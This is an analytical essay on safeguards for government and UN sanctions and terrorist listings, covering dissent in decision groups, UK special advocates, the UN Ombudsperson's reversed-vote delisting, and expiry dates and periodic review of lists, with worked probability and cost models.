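Dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy, which both rely on conflict, led to better recommendations than consensus did. Dialectical inquiry also brought out better assumptions than devil's advocacy. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and more eager to continue working together, which may help explain why organisations rarely keep an internal opponent for long. A 1989 experiment with managers again found that both forms of conflict produced better decisions than consensus.

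In a 1990 meta-analysis, Charles Schwenk found that devil's advocacy worked better than relying on an expert's plan alone. The advantage of dialectical inquiry was less clear.

Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers then tested whether a dissenter's sincerity matters. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), they compared a person who sincerely held a minority view with three kinds of devil's advocate, who differed in what the group knew about their own opinions. The sincere dissenter prompted more and better ideas than any of the three. In a related experiment that year, a devil's advocate seemed to make people think of more reasons for what they already believed.

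Later studies had similar results. Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey (2002) studied 201 employees and managers and found that real disagreement did more than devil's advocacy to stop groups from seeking only information that supported their first choice. In 2006 Schulz-Hardt and other colleagues gave 135 groups of three a hiring decision in which each member held different facts. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong favourite hardly ever found the best candidate. Groups that began divided found the best candidate more often, even when every member's first choice was wrong.

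An opponent can therefore be useful even when wrong, because disagreement makes people re-examine the evidence. None of these experiments involved secret evidence or a listed party with something to lose, so they apply more to panels of analysts than to courts. Still, they suggest that institutions should choose opponents who already doubt the threat definition, instead of giving the role to whoever is available. Team B shows that choosing a doubter is not enough. It would be safer to appoint two opponents for a criterion, one who thinks it too broad and one who thinks it too narrow, and to give both the same evidence.

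### The charge of false legitimacy

In 2004 the senior barrister Ian Macdonald resigned as a special advocate in protest against the indefinite detention of foreign terrorism suspects without trial. He said his role gave the system "false legitimacy". On this view, an advocate makes a hearing look fair even though the suspect still cannot answer the case, so governments find it easier to hold more such hearings.

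Later events give this objection some support. Parliament introduced closed hearings in 1997, mainly for deportation cases, and in 2013 extended them to ordinary civil claims, such as those for damages against the intelligence services. Many special advocates remain critical. In 2021 they responded to the government's evidence to an official review of closed hearings. UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice Review* (2021) noted that the government had not published that evidence.

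That review, the Ministry of Justice's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022) by the retired judge Sir Duncan Ouseley, sets out the government's defence. He explains that the older way to protect secret evidence was to exclude it from the case, so neither side could use it. As a result, the government had to settle some claims it might have won, and claimants could lose material that would have helped them, including evidence of official misconduct. Supporters of the 2013 law admitted in Parliament that they were choosing between "second-best solutions".

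This defence is convincing when a designation depends on secrets. If a judge cannot see the intelligence, a listed party may have no realistic way to overturn a decision based on it. In the People's Mujahedin case, the secret evidence helped the group. The defence is much weaker when the government could safely disclose more, and British judges have limited power to order it to. Once the government shows that disclosure would harm national security, judges cannot weigh that harm against the unfairness of secrecy.

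In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF (No 3)* (2009), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled on control orders, which imposed curfews and other restrictions on terrorism suspects. It held that suspects must learn enough about the allegations to give their special advocates effective instructions. *Control Orders* (Worthington) reproduces evidence to Parliament from 2010 in which a special advocate said that the government had since abandoned two of the three orders in the case. The evidence behind those two orders may have been weak, or ministers may have chosen to lift the restrictions rather than disclose secrets.

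The minimum does not apply to deportation or loss of citizenship. The Bingham Centre's commission proposed a strong presumption that everyone facing a closed hearing over a counter-terrorism measure should learn the core of the case. It also recommended appointing two special advocates, one of whom would not read the secret evidence and so could keep talking to the excluded party. The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation could examine how the hearings work. The government could still rely on some undisclosed evidence. But if a judge ordered it to reveal the core of its case and it refused, it would normally have to withdraw the decision or defend it with other evidence.

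## Independent review with a reversed vote: the UN sanctions lists

Special advocates argue before a judge who can overrule the designator. No court can overrule the UN Security Council, whose 15 member states can freeze people's assets and bar them from travelling abroad. National and European judges can only stop their own authorities from enforcing a listing. The Council has built its own review procedure in small steps since 2002. For its list of people and groups linked to al-Qaeda and Islamic State, it even reversed the vote, so that when an independent reviewer recommends removing a name, the name comes off unless all 15 members agree to keep it.

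### From no procedure to two

Each UN sanctions list has a committee of all 15 Security Council members, which decides by consensus, so any one member can normally block a removal. The Council first sanctioned an individual, the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, in April 2000, and listed people then had no way to ask for removal. *Enhancing the Legitimacy of UN Security Council Sanctions* (Biersteker and van den Herik, 2026) quotes a senior UN official who admitted that "no one thought about individual rights to due process at the outset". Officials had assumed that the targets would be prominent political figures. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the al-Qaeda list grew quickly, and people on it began to sue.

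| Year | Change | What a listed person could do | What removal required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | No procedure | Nothing | Consensus |
| 2002 | Requests through states | Ask their own government to approach the state that had proposed the listing | Agreement between the two states, then consensus |
| 2006 | Focal Point (resolution 1730) | Write to a UN office, which forwarded the request | Consensus |
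| 2009 | Ombudsperson for the al-Qaeda and Taliban list (resolution 1904) | Put their case to an independent reviewer | Consensus |
| 2011 | Reversed vote for the al-Qaeda list (resolution 1989) | The same | A recommendation that the members did not unanimously reject |
| 2024 | Stronger Focal Point for all other lists (resolution 2744) | Put their case to an official who may not recommend an outcome | Consensus |

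The 2002 procedure was useless to anyone whose own government would not help. The Focal Point solved that problem, but it did not consider whether a request had merit, only whether repeat requests contained anything new. Meanwhile, the Kadi litigation made Council members fear that European states would stop enforcing UN sanctions and that others would follow. In December 2009 the Council created the office of the Ombudsperson. Before the procedure was renewed in 2011, the first Ombudsperson, Canadian judge Kimberly Prost, proposed changes that led to the reversed vote.

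### One petition from start to finish

The UN put Lionel Dumont, a Frenchman, on its al-Qaeda list in June 2003, and two years later a French court convicted him for his part in a violent gang in the 1990s. His petition was the 109th that the Ombudsperson's office accepted. The Ombudsperson at the time was Richard Malanjum, a former chief justice of Malaysia, whose *Lettre datée du 28 mars 2025, adressée à la Présidente du Conseil* (Malanjum, 2025) gives the dates.

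1. **Acceptance.** The Ombudsperson sent Dumont's petition to the committee on 28 December 2023.
2. **Gathering information.** The Ombudsperson asks committee members, the state that proposed the listing and the petitioner's home state for evidence. This normally takes up to four months, with a possible extension of two. In Dumont's case it took all six, until 28 June 2024.
3. **Dialogue.** The Ombudsperson puts questions to the petitioner, usually in person, and writes a report with a recommendation. The limit is two months, again with a possible extension of two. Malanjum submitted this report on 28 October.
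4. **Committee stage.** After translation into the UN's six official languages, members read the report and question the Ombudsperson about it. Malanjum presented this one on 23 December.
5. **The 60 days.** If the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the sanctions end 60 days after the committee finishes considering the report, unless every member agrees before then to keep them. Dumont came off the list on 21 February 2025, exactly 60 days after the presentation.
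6. **Notification.** Dumont received formal notice and a redacted copy of the report on 19 March, almost 15 months after the process began.

The reversed vote applies only when the Ombudsperson recommends removing a name. If the Ombudsperson recommends keeping it, the name stays unless a member proposes removal and all the others agree. Refusals are also faster than removals. In three recent cases the committee refused the petition on the day Malanjum presented his report, whereas a successful petitioner's assets remain frozen for another two months.

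If the committee cannot agree to keep the name, any member can still contest the removal by having the question sent to the full Security Council, which has 60 days to decide. The sanctions stay in force in the meantime. The same 15 states sit on the Council, but there a resolution needs nine votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States) can veto it.

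### What the Ombudsperson looks for

The Ombudsperson assesses whether a "reasonable and credible basis" for the entry exists now. Malanjum (2024), in *Letter dated 27 September 2024 from the Ombudsperson*, explains that this is a fresh assessment, not a review of the original decision. He made no assumptions about what the committee knew when it listed someone. National court judgments did not bind him either, because a court might have answered a different question under a different standard.

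A petitioner can get off the list either by breaking with al-Qaeda or by showing that no adequate evidence ever linked him to it. The second ground matters because nobody heard his side when he was listed.

Malanjum also expected states that wanted to keep the entry to answer the petitioner's explanation with more than the published summary of reasons, or at least to say why the summary was still valid. In practice this places much of the burden of proof on the designator, although the standard of proof is low.

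The Ombudsperson cannot force states to hand over evidence. By 2025 the office had 22 agreements or arrangements for access to classified information. In the two cases that ended between March and September 2024, seven states did not reply to its requests. However, the Ombudsperson can rely only on information gathered during the review, so a state's decision to withhold evidence may lead to the entry being removed from the list.

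Unlike a British special advocate, the Ombudsperson can keep questioning the petitioner after reading secret material, as long as the questions do not reveal it. But nobody in the process has the job of arguing for the petitioner, and in 48 of the first 112 cases the petitioner had no lawyer.

### The arithmetic of the reversed vote

Suppose each of the 15 members independently favours a removal with probability 0.8. Under ordinary consensus, the chance that all 15 agree to it is 0.8 to the 15th power, or about 3.5 percent. Under the reversed vote, the name stays only if all 15 oppose removal, and the chance of that is 0.2 to the 15th power, or about one in 30 billion.

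| Chance that each member favours removal | Removal under consensus | Removal by simple majority | Removal under the reversed vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 46% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 80% | 3.5% | 99.6% | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 0.003% | 50% | Over 99.9% |
| 20% | Almost 0 | 0.4% | 96.5% |

Even when each member has only a 20 percent chance of favouring removal, the reversed vote removes the name almost every time, so it is a poor way to find out what the members think. It hands the decision to the Ombudsperson unless the members unanimously oppose removal, so how well it works depends on the Ombudsperson's judgement.

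The assumption that members vote independently is unrealistic. Members read the same report, allies share intelligence, and governments with no information of their own may follow the state that proposed the name. Members also bargain over other business. If all 15 always voted alike and favoured removal in 80 percent of cases, both consensus and the reversed vote would remove the name in 80 percent of cases. The chance that the name stays listed under the reversed vote would rise from one in 30 billion to one in five.

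Real committees fall somewhere between these extremes, and the two rules differ most when only one member objects. Suppose 14 members would follow a recommendation to remove a name, but the state that proposed the listing always objects. Under consensus the name never comes off, but under the reversed vote it always does, because the objector would need all 14 other members to agree to keep it.

The rule also changes who takes the blame, because governments no longer have to agree by consensus to unfreeze the money of someone they once called a terrorist. A nervous government can do nothing for 60 days and point to the Ombudsperson's recommendation if the removal turns out badly.

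Referral to the full Council could undo much of this. If removal then required a Council resolution, and each member still favoured it with probability 0.8, the chance of success would fall to about 33 percent. Nearly all of that drop comes from the veto, because any of the five permanent members could block removal by voting against it. But a Council veto is politically harder to use because it is public, unlike committee meetings. Biersteker and van den Herik report that the Council has never overturned one of the Ombudsperson's recommendations.

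### Results on the al-Qaeda list

By 28 March 2025, 105 petitions had gone through the full process. The committee granted 72 (69 percent) and refused 33, removing 67 people and 28 entities from the list (Malanjum). At least one more removal followed on 9 June, according to a UN notice in Bahamas Customs' *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry* (2025).

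In more than two thirds of cases, states could not establish, or chose not to try to establish, even a "reasonable and credible basis" for the listing, a far lower standard than proof that someone probably supports al-Qaeda. This does not mean that two thirds of the whole list was wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to petition, and some petitioners deserved their listing at first but had since changed.

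The unbroken record of accepted recommendations is harder to interpret. Members may have found the Ombudspersons' reasoning convincing, or may have disagreed with it but failed to gather 15 votes. Ombudspersons may also have avoided recommendations that a powerful member would fight. The reversed vote gives them less reason to be so cautious, but outsiders cannot check whether they have been, because the reports are secret.

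Biersteker and van den Herik compiled a list of 50 challenges to UN listings that courts and similar bodies concluded by 2023. All but one of the 19 that ended before the Ombudsperson started work in 2010 concerned the al-Qaeda list, compared with none of the 13 that ended after 2017. They credit the Ombudsperson with this change, and note that some courts now decline to hear a case until the listed person has gone to the Ombudsperson.

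The explanation is plausible but probably incomplete, because petitions to the Ombudsperson have become rarer too. The office had accepted 99 by 16 December 2021, according to United Nations (2021), or almost nine a year. It accepted only 13 more by March 2025, or about four a year. If people had simply switched from the courts to the Ombudsperson, petitions should not have fallen so much. Some of the people most able to sue, including Kadi, had already left the list.

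Other people leave the list without using the Ombudsperson. In November 2025 the Security Council delisted Ahmed al-Sharaa, Syria's new president and the former leader of the al-Qaeda affiliate Al-Nusrah Front. Fourteen members voted for the resolution and China abstained. An abstention does not stop a resolution, but a Chinese objection in the committee would have blocked an ordinary removal request.

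On 24 October 2026 the committee removed three more men, two listed as regional leaders of Al-Nusrah and one as a fundraiser for it. The state that had proposed their names requested the removal, according to a UN press release in Mr. Sanctions' *October 26, 2026* (2026). The reversed vote also applies to such requests. A listed person has little need of an Ombudsperson if the state that proposed the listing now supports removal, so the office matters most to people whom no government wants to help.

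### The Focal Point and the other lists

In 2025 the UN had 879 designations in force, and 536 of them, or 61 percent, were on lists that the Ombudsperson does not cover. These include the lists for Libya, North Korea and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. People on them have to use the Focal Point.

By 5 March 2024 the Focal Point had received 124 requests and finished processing 116, according to United Nations (2024). Fifty-eight applicants remained listed. Across the lists for Congo, Libya and Mali, three people came off through this procedure and 17 stayed. On the list for Liberia, however, 11 came off and seven stayed.

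The Focal Point's overall record looks much worse than the Ombudsperson's, but they handled different kinds of cases. The al-Qaeda list targets support for terrorism, while many of the others put pressure on commanders and politicians during a war. Some people also applied to the Focal Point two or three times, so the number of requests is a poor basis for a success rate. The Council gradually wound down its Liberia sanctions after the civil war there ended in 2003, which probably explains the higher number of removals from that list better than any feature of the Focal Point does. The lack of a reversed vote must have kept some names on the other lists, but these figures cannot show how many.

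The case of Aisha Qadhafi, a daughter of the former Libyan ruler, shows how much a petitioner may depend on political support. In April 2021 an EU court annulled the EU's measures against her, and the EU lost its appeal two years later. Her UN listing did not depend on either judgment. She applied through the Focal Point with the Libyan government's support, and in October 2023 the committee lifted her travel ban. Biersteker and van den Herik note that the UN freeze on her assets remained.

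Resolution 2744, adopted in July 2024, made the Focal Point's process more like the Ombudsperson's. The Focal Point now gathers information for up to four months, then spends two months passing questions and answers between the petitioner and the states concerned. It then sends the committee a confidential report setting out the main arguments. But it may not recommend an outcome, so there is no recommendation to which a reversed vote could apply. The committee still decides by consensus, so one member can keep a name on the list however weak the evidence in the report.

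The new procedure also had trouble starting. When Biersteker and van den Herik completed their article, the Secretary-General had not yet appointed anyone to the stronger post, largely because the permanent members disagreed. Their article proposes ways around some of the resolution's limits that would not require amending it. The Focal Point could arrange the arguments so that a careful reader could see which conclusion they supported, and committees could routinely decide every case instead of letting some lapse.

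Extending the Ombudsperson's mandate to every list would be simpler. When several Council members discussed this informally in April 2022, most but not all favoured it. The objection is that sanctions can be a bargaining tool. A mediator might offer to have a militia leader's name removed in return for a ceasefire, and could not make that offer if an independent reviewer had already removed the name. This is a serious argument for letting diplomats decide the timing of some removals, but it does not justify keeping someone listed through mistaken identity, since that person cannot deliver a ceasefire. The Council could allow a reviewer to recommend removal when an entry has no factual basis, and keep political control over other removals.

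Biersteker and van den Herik also worry that the weaker Focal Point model will spread. The Focal Point serves 14 sanctions regimes and the Ombudsperson only one, so Council members may come to treat the Focal Point as the normal procedure and the Ombudsperson as an exception to cut back. If the Council ended the al-Qaeda sanctions, the Ombudsperson's role would end too.

### An office that depends on the Council

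The Ombudsperson can prevail over 14 objecting governments in a single case but has little job security. Malanjum worked under a consultant's contract that depended on approval of the UN budget, and the UN could not guarantee funding for longer periods. The Secretariat, which serves the Council, also administers the Ombudsperson's office and staff. Malanjum acknowledged that the Secretariat had increasingly let him manage them independently, but he did not consider this full autonomy.

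The UN's shortage of cash then began to affect cases. In one, Malanjum had to cancel interviews with the petitioner and a character witness, along with meetings with local officials, because there was no money for travel. The committee granted two extra months, and the trip eventually took place. The petitioner had agreed to the delay, and Malanjum judged that it had not made the process unfair, but he warned against treating it as a precedent. Meeting petitioners in person helps an Ombudsperson judge whether they are telling the truth, and some governments will discuss sensitive intelligence only face to face.

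Cuts to translation caused delays that were less visible. Malanjum took longer to decide whether to accept a petition, and the committee waited longer for reports in all six languages. A petitioner's assets stay frozen throughout, so each delay prolongs the sanctions without anyone having to defend them.

In March 2025 Malanjum resigned effective 1 October, giving nearly seven months' notice so that the UN could find a successor in time. In an earlier handover, the post had stood empty from 8 August 2017 until a new Ombudsperson was appointed on 24 May 2018 (United Nations (2018)). The office has no deputy who can step in. It was again reporting to the Council in 2026, on its work from 16 December 2025 to 14 July 2026, according to a list of documents in United Nations' *September/August 2026* (2026).

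The mandate runs only until June 2027, according to Security Council Report's *S/RES/2734*. Renewing it takes a resolution, which any permanent member can veto. A permanent member that cannot stop one removal could therefore threaten to end the whole procedure by blocking renewal, or demand a weaker mandate in exchange for allowing it.

Few people now use the procedure. The al-Qaeda list has roughly 340 names, but the office accepted only one new petition in the year to March 2025. Malanjum thought many listed people did not know the procedure existed, and he travelled around Southeast Asia to publicise it and recruit lawyers willing to work without pay. Others may be dead, in hiding or unwilling to draw attention to themselves. The reversed vote does not help any of them, because it takes effect only after someone petitions.

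Secrecy creates a different problem. Since June 2024, petitioners have received a redacted copy of the report on their own case instead of a summary, whether or not their petition succeeds. But the reports are not public, and the names of unsuccessful petitioners stay secret. So a new petitioner cannot look up what persuaded the Ombudsperson in a similar case, and scholars cannot check whether different Ombudspersons apply the same standard. When someone petitions again, the Council's permanent members can consult the earlier report, but its ten elected members may not have access to it.

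Malanjum suggested publishing redacted reports on successful petitions. He recognised that states might share less intelligence if they expected it to appear in the reports. A shorter public statement of the legal reasoning, without the evidence, would avoid most of that risk and still let later petitioners learn from earlier cases.

A UN listing may also keep affecting people after they are removed from the list. Banks can still treat it as a sign of risk, and Biersteker and van den Herik propose legal help for people in that position. While a listing is in force, some states impose restrictions that the sanctions do not require. In Guinea-Bissau, for example, the authorities prevented people under UN sanctions from running for office.

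### Entries can change, but criteria stay with the Council

The Ombudsperson reviews whether one person still belongs on the list, but cannot recommend changing the listing rule. That rule covers financing, arming, recruiting for or "otherwise supporting" al-Qaeda or Islamic State.

The Council can change the criterion or the scope of the review whenever enough members agree. On 17 June 2011, the same day it adopted the reversed vote, it moved the Taliban entries to a separate list outside the Ombudsperson's mandate, partly to make removals easier to use in peace talks. By March 2024 the Focal Point had processed three requests from people on the Taliban list. None led to a removal, although one person came off the list at a government's request while his case was pending. In December 2015 the Council added Islamic State to the name of the remaining list. Listed people had no right to be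 heard on either change.

The Council has not set precise criteria for removal either. Biersteker and van den Herik explain that it fears constraining mediators. Vague criteria do give negotiators flexibility, but they also leave listed people unsure what they must do to get off the list, which weakens the incentive to change that sanctions are supposed to create.

An Ombudsperson can influence the rules indirectly, through half-yearly reports to the Council. Resolution 2734 included several of Malanjum's proposals for the procedure in 2024, among them the redacted reports for petitioners. The half-yearly reports could also include evidence about the criterion for listing. If most of the failed entries rested on the words "otherwise supporting", an Ombudsperson could report that pattern without naming anyone or revealing intelligence. The Council would not have to respond, but its members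 would know which part of their definition had led to most of the mistakes.

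## Expiry dates, provisional listings and compulsory review

The UN Ombudsperson can act only when a listed person petitions, and few do. Expiry dates, provisional listings and compulsory reviews set deadlines that apply without a petition. They differ in what happens to an entry if nobody acts in time.

| Device | If nobody acts by the deadline | If the designator acts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
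| Expiry date | The entry lapses | The entry runs until the next expiry date | US terrorist listings from 1997 to 2004 (two years) |
| Provisional listing | The entry lapses | The entry becomes permanent | US temporary drug scheduling (two years) |
| Compulsory review | The entry stays | The entry stays or goes, and another review follows | The EU terrorist list (six months) |

An expiry date or a provisional listing lets officials act on early evidence without committing themselves for good. If the evidence was wrong, the harm can end at the deadline even if nobody in government wants to admit the mistake. In August 2010, for example, Britain let its financial sanctions on six Northern Irish groups, including the Real IRA, lapse. David Anderson, then the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, remarked in *Report on the Terrorism Acts in 2012* (2013) that this happened "with little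 publicity or apparent fuss". The reviewer is a lawyer outside government who reads the secret files and reports on the law but cannot overrule ministers.

But a deadline can make a bad measure easier to adopt. Legislators who doubt the measure may vote for it because they expect it to be temporary.

### Provisional drug listings

Since 1984 the US attorney general has been able to put a new drug in Schedule I temporarily to avoid "an imminent hazard to the public safety". The DEA, which exercises this power, has to consider only three of the usual eight factors: the history of abuse, its extent and the risk to public health. A temporary listing now lasts two years, plus one more if the ordinary procedure is under way.

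In September 2002 the DEA used its temporary listing power on two party drugs, BZP and TFMPP. In 2004 it made the BZP listing permanent but let the TFMPP listing lapse. The stopgap listing of cannabis had no expiry date.

A legislature can always extend an expiry date. In February 2018 the DEA temporarily listed a whole class of chemicals related to fentanyl, including ones that nobody had yet made, so the order worked more like a new criterion than a single entry on the list. Congress extended the order before it could lapse in 2020, extended it several more times, and made it permanent in July 2025. The deadline limited the DEA's power and meant that Congress had to vote to keep the listing, but Congress could do that without reconsidering the definition.

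### How often to review

Reviewing entries more often costs more but catches wrong entries sooner. A simple model balances the cost of reviews against the harm from wrong entries. Let λ be the yearly rate at which correct entries become wrong, h the harm from leaving a wrong entry in place for a year, c the cost of one review, and T the number of years between reviews.

Reviews then cost c/T a year. An entry that turns wrong does so, on average, halfway between two reviews, so it stays wrong for T/2 years. The expected harm is therefore λhT/2 a year, and the total yearly cost is about

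c/T + λhT/2

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is lowest where its rate of change, −c/T² + λh/2, equals zero, which gives

T = √(2c/λh)

If 5 percent of entries become wrong each year (λ = 0.05), each year that an entry stays wrong costs 100, and each review costs 10, the best interval between reviews is √(2 × 10 / (0.05 × 100)), or two years.

| Years between reviews | Yearly cost of reviews | Yearly harm from wrong entries | Total |
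|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 7.5 | 10.8 |
| 5 | 2 | 12.5 | 14.5 |

A rough estimate is good enough, since reviewing every three years costs only 8 percent more than reviewing every two, but a larger error matters. Officials pay for reviews, while listed parties bear most of the harm. If officials counted only a hundredth of that harm, they would set h at 1 and review every 20 years, which is a reason for the law to fix the interval.

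The model assumes that every entry starts out right and has a small, constant risk of becoming wrong. Neither assumption is likely to hold for a listing made in a hurry, so its first deadline should come early. The model also assumes that each review removes every wrong entry and no right ones.

That last assumption has a large effect. If a review has only a 20 percent chance of catching a wrong entry, the entry survives four reviews on average before one removes it. With reviews every two years, it stays wrong for about nine years instead of one. The best interval for such weak reviews is about eight months, and even then the yearly cost is 30. A review that catches every wrong entry would be cheaper overall even if each review cost four times as much. The best interval would then be four years, and the yearly cost would be 20.

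### Fourteen banned groups in Britain

Until 2014 the British Home Office reviewed every international group on its list of banned groups about once a year, and no review led to a removal. Anderson watched one of these review meetings in 2011. According to the Bingham Centre, officials had no supporting information from the previous five years on some groups, but they classed them as "difficult cases" and kept the bans.

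In 2013 Anderson reported that a preliminary government analysis had found 14 groups that might no longer meet the legal test. For some, there was no evidence of terrorism since before 2000. The Home Secretary, Theresa May, agreed to a process for removing such groups, with a timetable pointing to early 2014. By February 2014 the government had abandoned the plan without removing any of the 14, and it stopped the annual reviews as well. A separate set of 14 groups connected with Northern Ireland had never had annual reviews.

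Anderson quoted a legal scholar's remark that a minister would need "almost eccentric courage" to lift a ban on a group that had once been involved in terrorism. An expiry date would require less courage, because the minister could let the ban end. Officials across government discussed the idea seriously but shelved it, mainly because they feared the consequences in Northern Ireland.

In 2018 Anderson, by then a member of the House of Lords, tried to make yearly published reviews a legal duty. In *No review process for proscribed organisations*, Lander (2018) reported that the minister, Baroness Williams, preferred to rely on applications from the groups themselves. Williams warned that lifting restrictions too soon on groups that had only become less visible could alarm the public.

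Jonathan Hall, who became Independent Reviewer in 2019, took up the argument. Hall (2020), in *The Terrorism Acts in 2018*, answered three government objections to regular review:

- **Anyone affected can already apply for removal.** Hall replied that the right to apply does not justify punishing people for supporting a group that no longer poses a threat. Applications can also fail on a technicality. One for the Red Hand Commando, a loyalist group in Northern Ireland, failed in 2017 because the rules require applicants to show their position in the group or their authority to act for it, which is difficult when a group is falling apart.
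- **Removals could unsettle the peace in Northern Ireland.** Hall accepted that this was a serious concern. But if those bans must continue, he argued, Parliament can widen the criterion to cover groups that have been concerned in terrorism in the past.
- **Reviews would divert staff.** Hall thought the government had exaggerated the burden. It had already promised to consider fresh information that cast serious doubt on a ban, even if nobody had applied.

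Hall's second answer separates a group's entry on the list from the criterion for listing it. Ministers had been keeping old bans by overlooking the criterion. A deadline would make them either remove the group or ask Parliament openly for a wider criterion. A wider criterion might be worse, since it could keep a reformed group on the list forever, but Parliament would at least have debated it.

Anderson proposed that bans last two years. Hall suggested about three, and the Bingham Centre's commission chose five in November 2025. With the 98 groups then on the list, those limits would require about 49, 33 or 20 renewal decisions a year. The commission found that only four groups had ever come off the list.

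The proposals also differ in who would check a renewal. Under Hall's plan, the Home Secretary's renewal would stand unless Parliament voted to annul it. Under the commission's plan, the Proscribed Organisations Appeal Commission would have to decide within 12 months whether each new ban or renewal was necessary and proportionate, even if nobody appealed. Anderson had earlier pointed out that if court review is automatic, nobody may come forward to argue against the ban. Appointing a special advocate to do so would help.

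The commission's plan is stronger. Five years is a long time to leave a mistaken ban in place, but the tribunal would examine each ban in its first year, when a hurried decision is most likely to be wrong. A second check matters because officials seem to scrutinise new bans more closely than old ones. In *The Terrorism Acts in 2024*, Hall (2026) praised the level of debate and internal challenge in the official group that recommends bans, whose meetings he has attended since 2019. But that group no longer reviews the whole list. In November 2026 the government appointed Rupert Jones, a former judge, to succeed Hall (Home Office, *Reviewer of state threats and terrorism legislation appointed*, 2026).

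### Expiry and review on other terrorist lists

The United States has tried both an expiry date and compulsory review on the same list. In October 1997 the State Department listed its first 30 foreign terrorist organisations, and each listing lapsed after two years unless the secretary of state renewed it. Three lapsed in 1999, including that of the Khmer Rouge, the former rulers of Cambodia. Two more lapsed in 2001.

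In December 2004 Congress replaced the expiry date with a right to petition and a compulsory review whenever five years pass without a petition leading to one. No court may examine the result of a five-year review. The next removal from the list came in 2009. ETA, a Basque separatist group, dissolved in 2018 but stayed on the list until May 2022. Under the old rule, its listing would have come up for renewal within two years of its dissolution.

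The comparison is only weak evidence for expiry dates. Officials had more reason to fear removing a group by mistake after the attacks of September 2001, and they let no listing lapse in 2003, when the expiry date was still in force. Renewal also took a lot of work, because the department had to prepare a new file on every group every two years.

EU governments must review their terrorist list at least every six months, but entries stay on the list during the review. The People's Mujahedin remained listed through more than six years of such reviews. The Council must show that a risk continues, as EU judges later confirmed, so the reviews gave courts a recent decision to examine. In that case, frequent review seems to have served mainly to create opportunities for lawsuits.

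When renewal needs unanimity, an expiry date can lead to entries being removed through bargaining rather than a judgement about the evidence. The EU's sanctions on people and companies over Russia's war in Ukraine lapse every six months unless all member governments renew them, so a single government can threaten to end the whole list. In March 2025, the EU dropped four people after Hungary threatened to block renewal. That December, EU governments changed the legal basis for the freeze on Russia's central bank assets so that it would no longer need renewal every six months.

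### A two-year review that took ten years

The US government restricts who may possess certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, which it calls select agents. The first list, in 1997, had 42 entries. According to *Pathogen Security*, a committee advised by outside experts chose them from the export-control list of the Australia Group, an informal group of governments. Since 2002 the law has required officials to review and republish the list every two years.

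Three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that infect livestock and sometimes people, show how little such a duty may achieve. The agriculture department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) finished its third review in October 2012, as APHIS's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002* (2012) records. The removal of the three species then took most of the next decade:

1. In February 2015 a health department notice in the Federal Register (2015) asked for views on changing their listing.
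2. In January 2017 the health department decided not to finalise its proposed changes to the list, in CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2017). The agriculture department made the same decision, according to Mondaq's *APHIS reviews select agent and toxin list*.
3. In March 2020 the agriculture department asked the public again and received 221 comments, as the Federal Register's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002* (2020) shows.
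4. In January 2024 it formally proposed removal.
5. On 16 January 2025 the three species came off the list.

In its final rule, *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002* (2024), APHIS states that it had started the review within two years of completing the previous one. On that reading, the law limits the gap between reviews but not how long a review takes. A better rule would set a date for the decision.

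Fifty-five comments on the 2024 proposal supported removing at least one of the three species, and two opposed it. Researchers, livestock groups and state animal health officials argued that the bacteria were unlikely weapons and that the restrictions were holding back work on vaccines for wildlife. One opponent wanted to wait for a better vaccine. APHIS answered that antibiotics were widely available and that deaths were rare.

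Congress also changed the criterion in 2018, between the failed attempt and the successful one. It told the agriculture department to consider whether a listing would seriously impede research on a disease, and whether that harm would substantially outweigh the risk of leaving the agent off the list. The change probably helped the researchers, though officials had already been considering removal. It also addressed the loss of evidence, a problem that had helped keep cannabis in Schedule I. Government scientists expect the removal to let laboratories share more specimens with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, according to *Brucellosis Surveillance*.

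The bacteria were still regulated after their removal from the list. Livestock outbreaks must still be reported under other rules, and the recommended laboratory precautions stayed the same. Officials risk less by removing an entry when other safeguards remain in force.

A reviewer who treats the existing list as the standard of accuracy may repeat its mistakes. *Application of multi-criteria decision analysis techniques and decision support framework* tested scoring methods for the agriculture department's review and used the current list as a reference point. Comparing scores with the list is a sensible way to find surprising ones, but if officials adjusted a method until it reproduced the list, the match would no longer be evidence that the entries were right.

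### National emergencies and temporary laws

In 1973 a US Senate committee discovered that four national emergencies were still in force, the oldest from 1933. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, under which an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Many American sanctions lists depend on emergencies declared under this system, so letting one lapse can remove both the criterion for listing and every entry made under it.

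Presidents have nevertheless renewed the emergency over Iran, declared in November 1979, more than 45 times. Renewal takes only a short notice from the same office that declared the emergency. The Act also requires both houses of Congress to consider ending each emergency every six months, but neither house held a vote to end one until 2019. Congress voted twice that year to end President Trump's emergency on the Mexican border, and he vetoed both resolutions. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house. Congress had given itself the power to end an emergency without the president's agreement, but the Supreme Court ruled that kind of power unconstitutional in 1983.

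Temporary counter-terrorism laws have a mixed record. Britain's Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act of 1974 was due to last six months, but Parliament kept renewing or replacing it until the permanent Terrorism Act 2000 took effect. In the United States, 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act of 2001 were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made 14 permanent in 2006 and kept extending the other two until they lapsed in 2020. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act also lapsed, in 2026.

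The expiry date worked better in Canada. Its 2001 anti-terrorism law let police make preventive arrests and let judges compel witnesses to testify before any charge, but both powers would expire after five years unless Parliament extended them. In February 2007 the House of Commons voted 159 to 124 against an extension, because the minority government could not persuade enough members of other parties. The expiry date therefore gave Canadians a second debate and six years without the powers, which Parliament restored in 2013.

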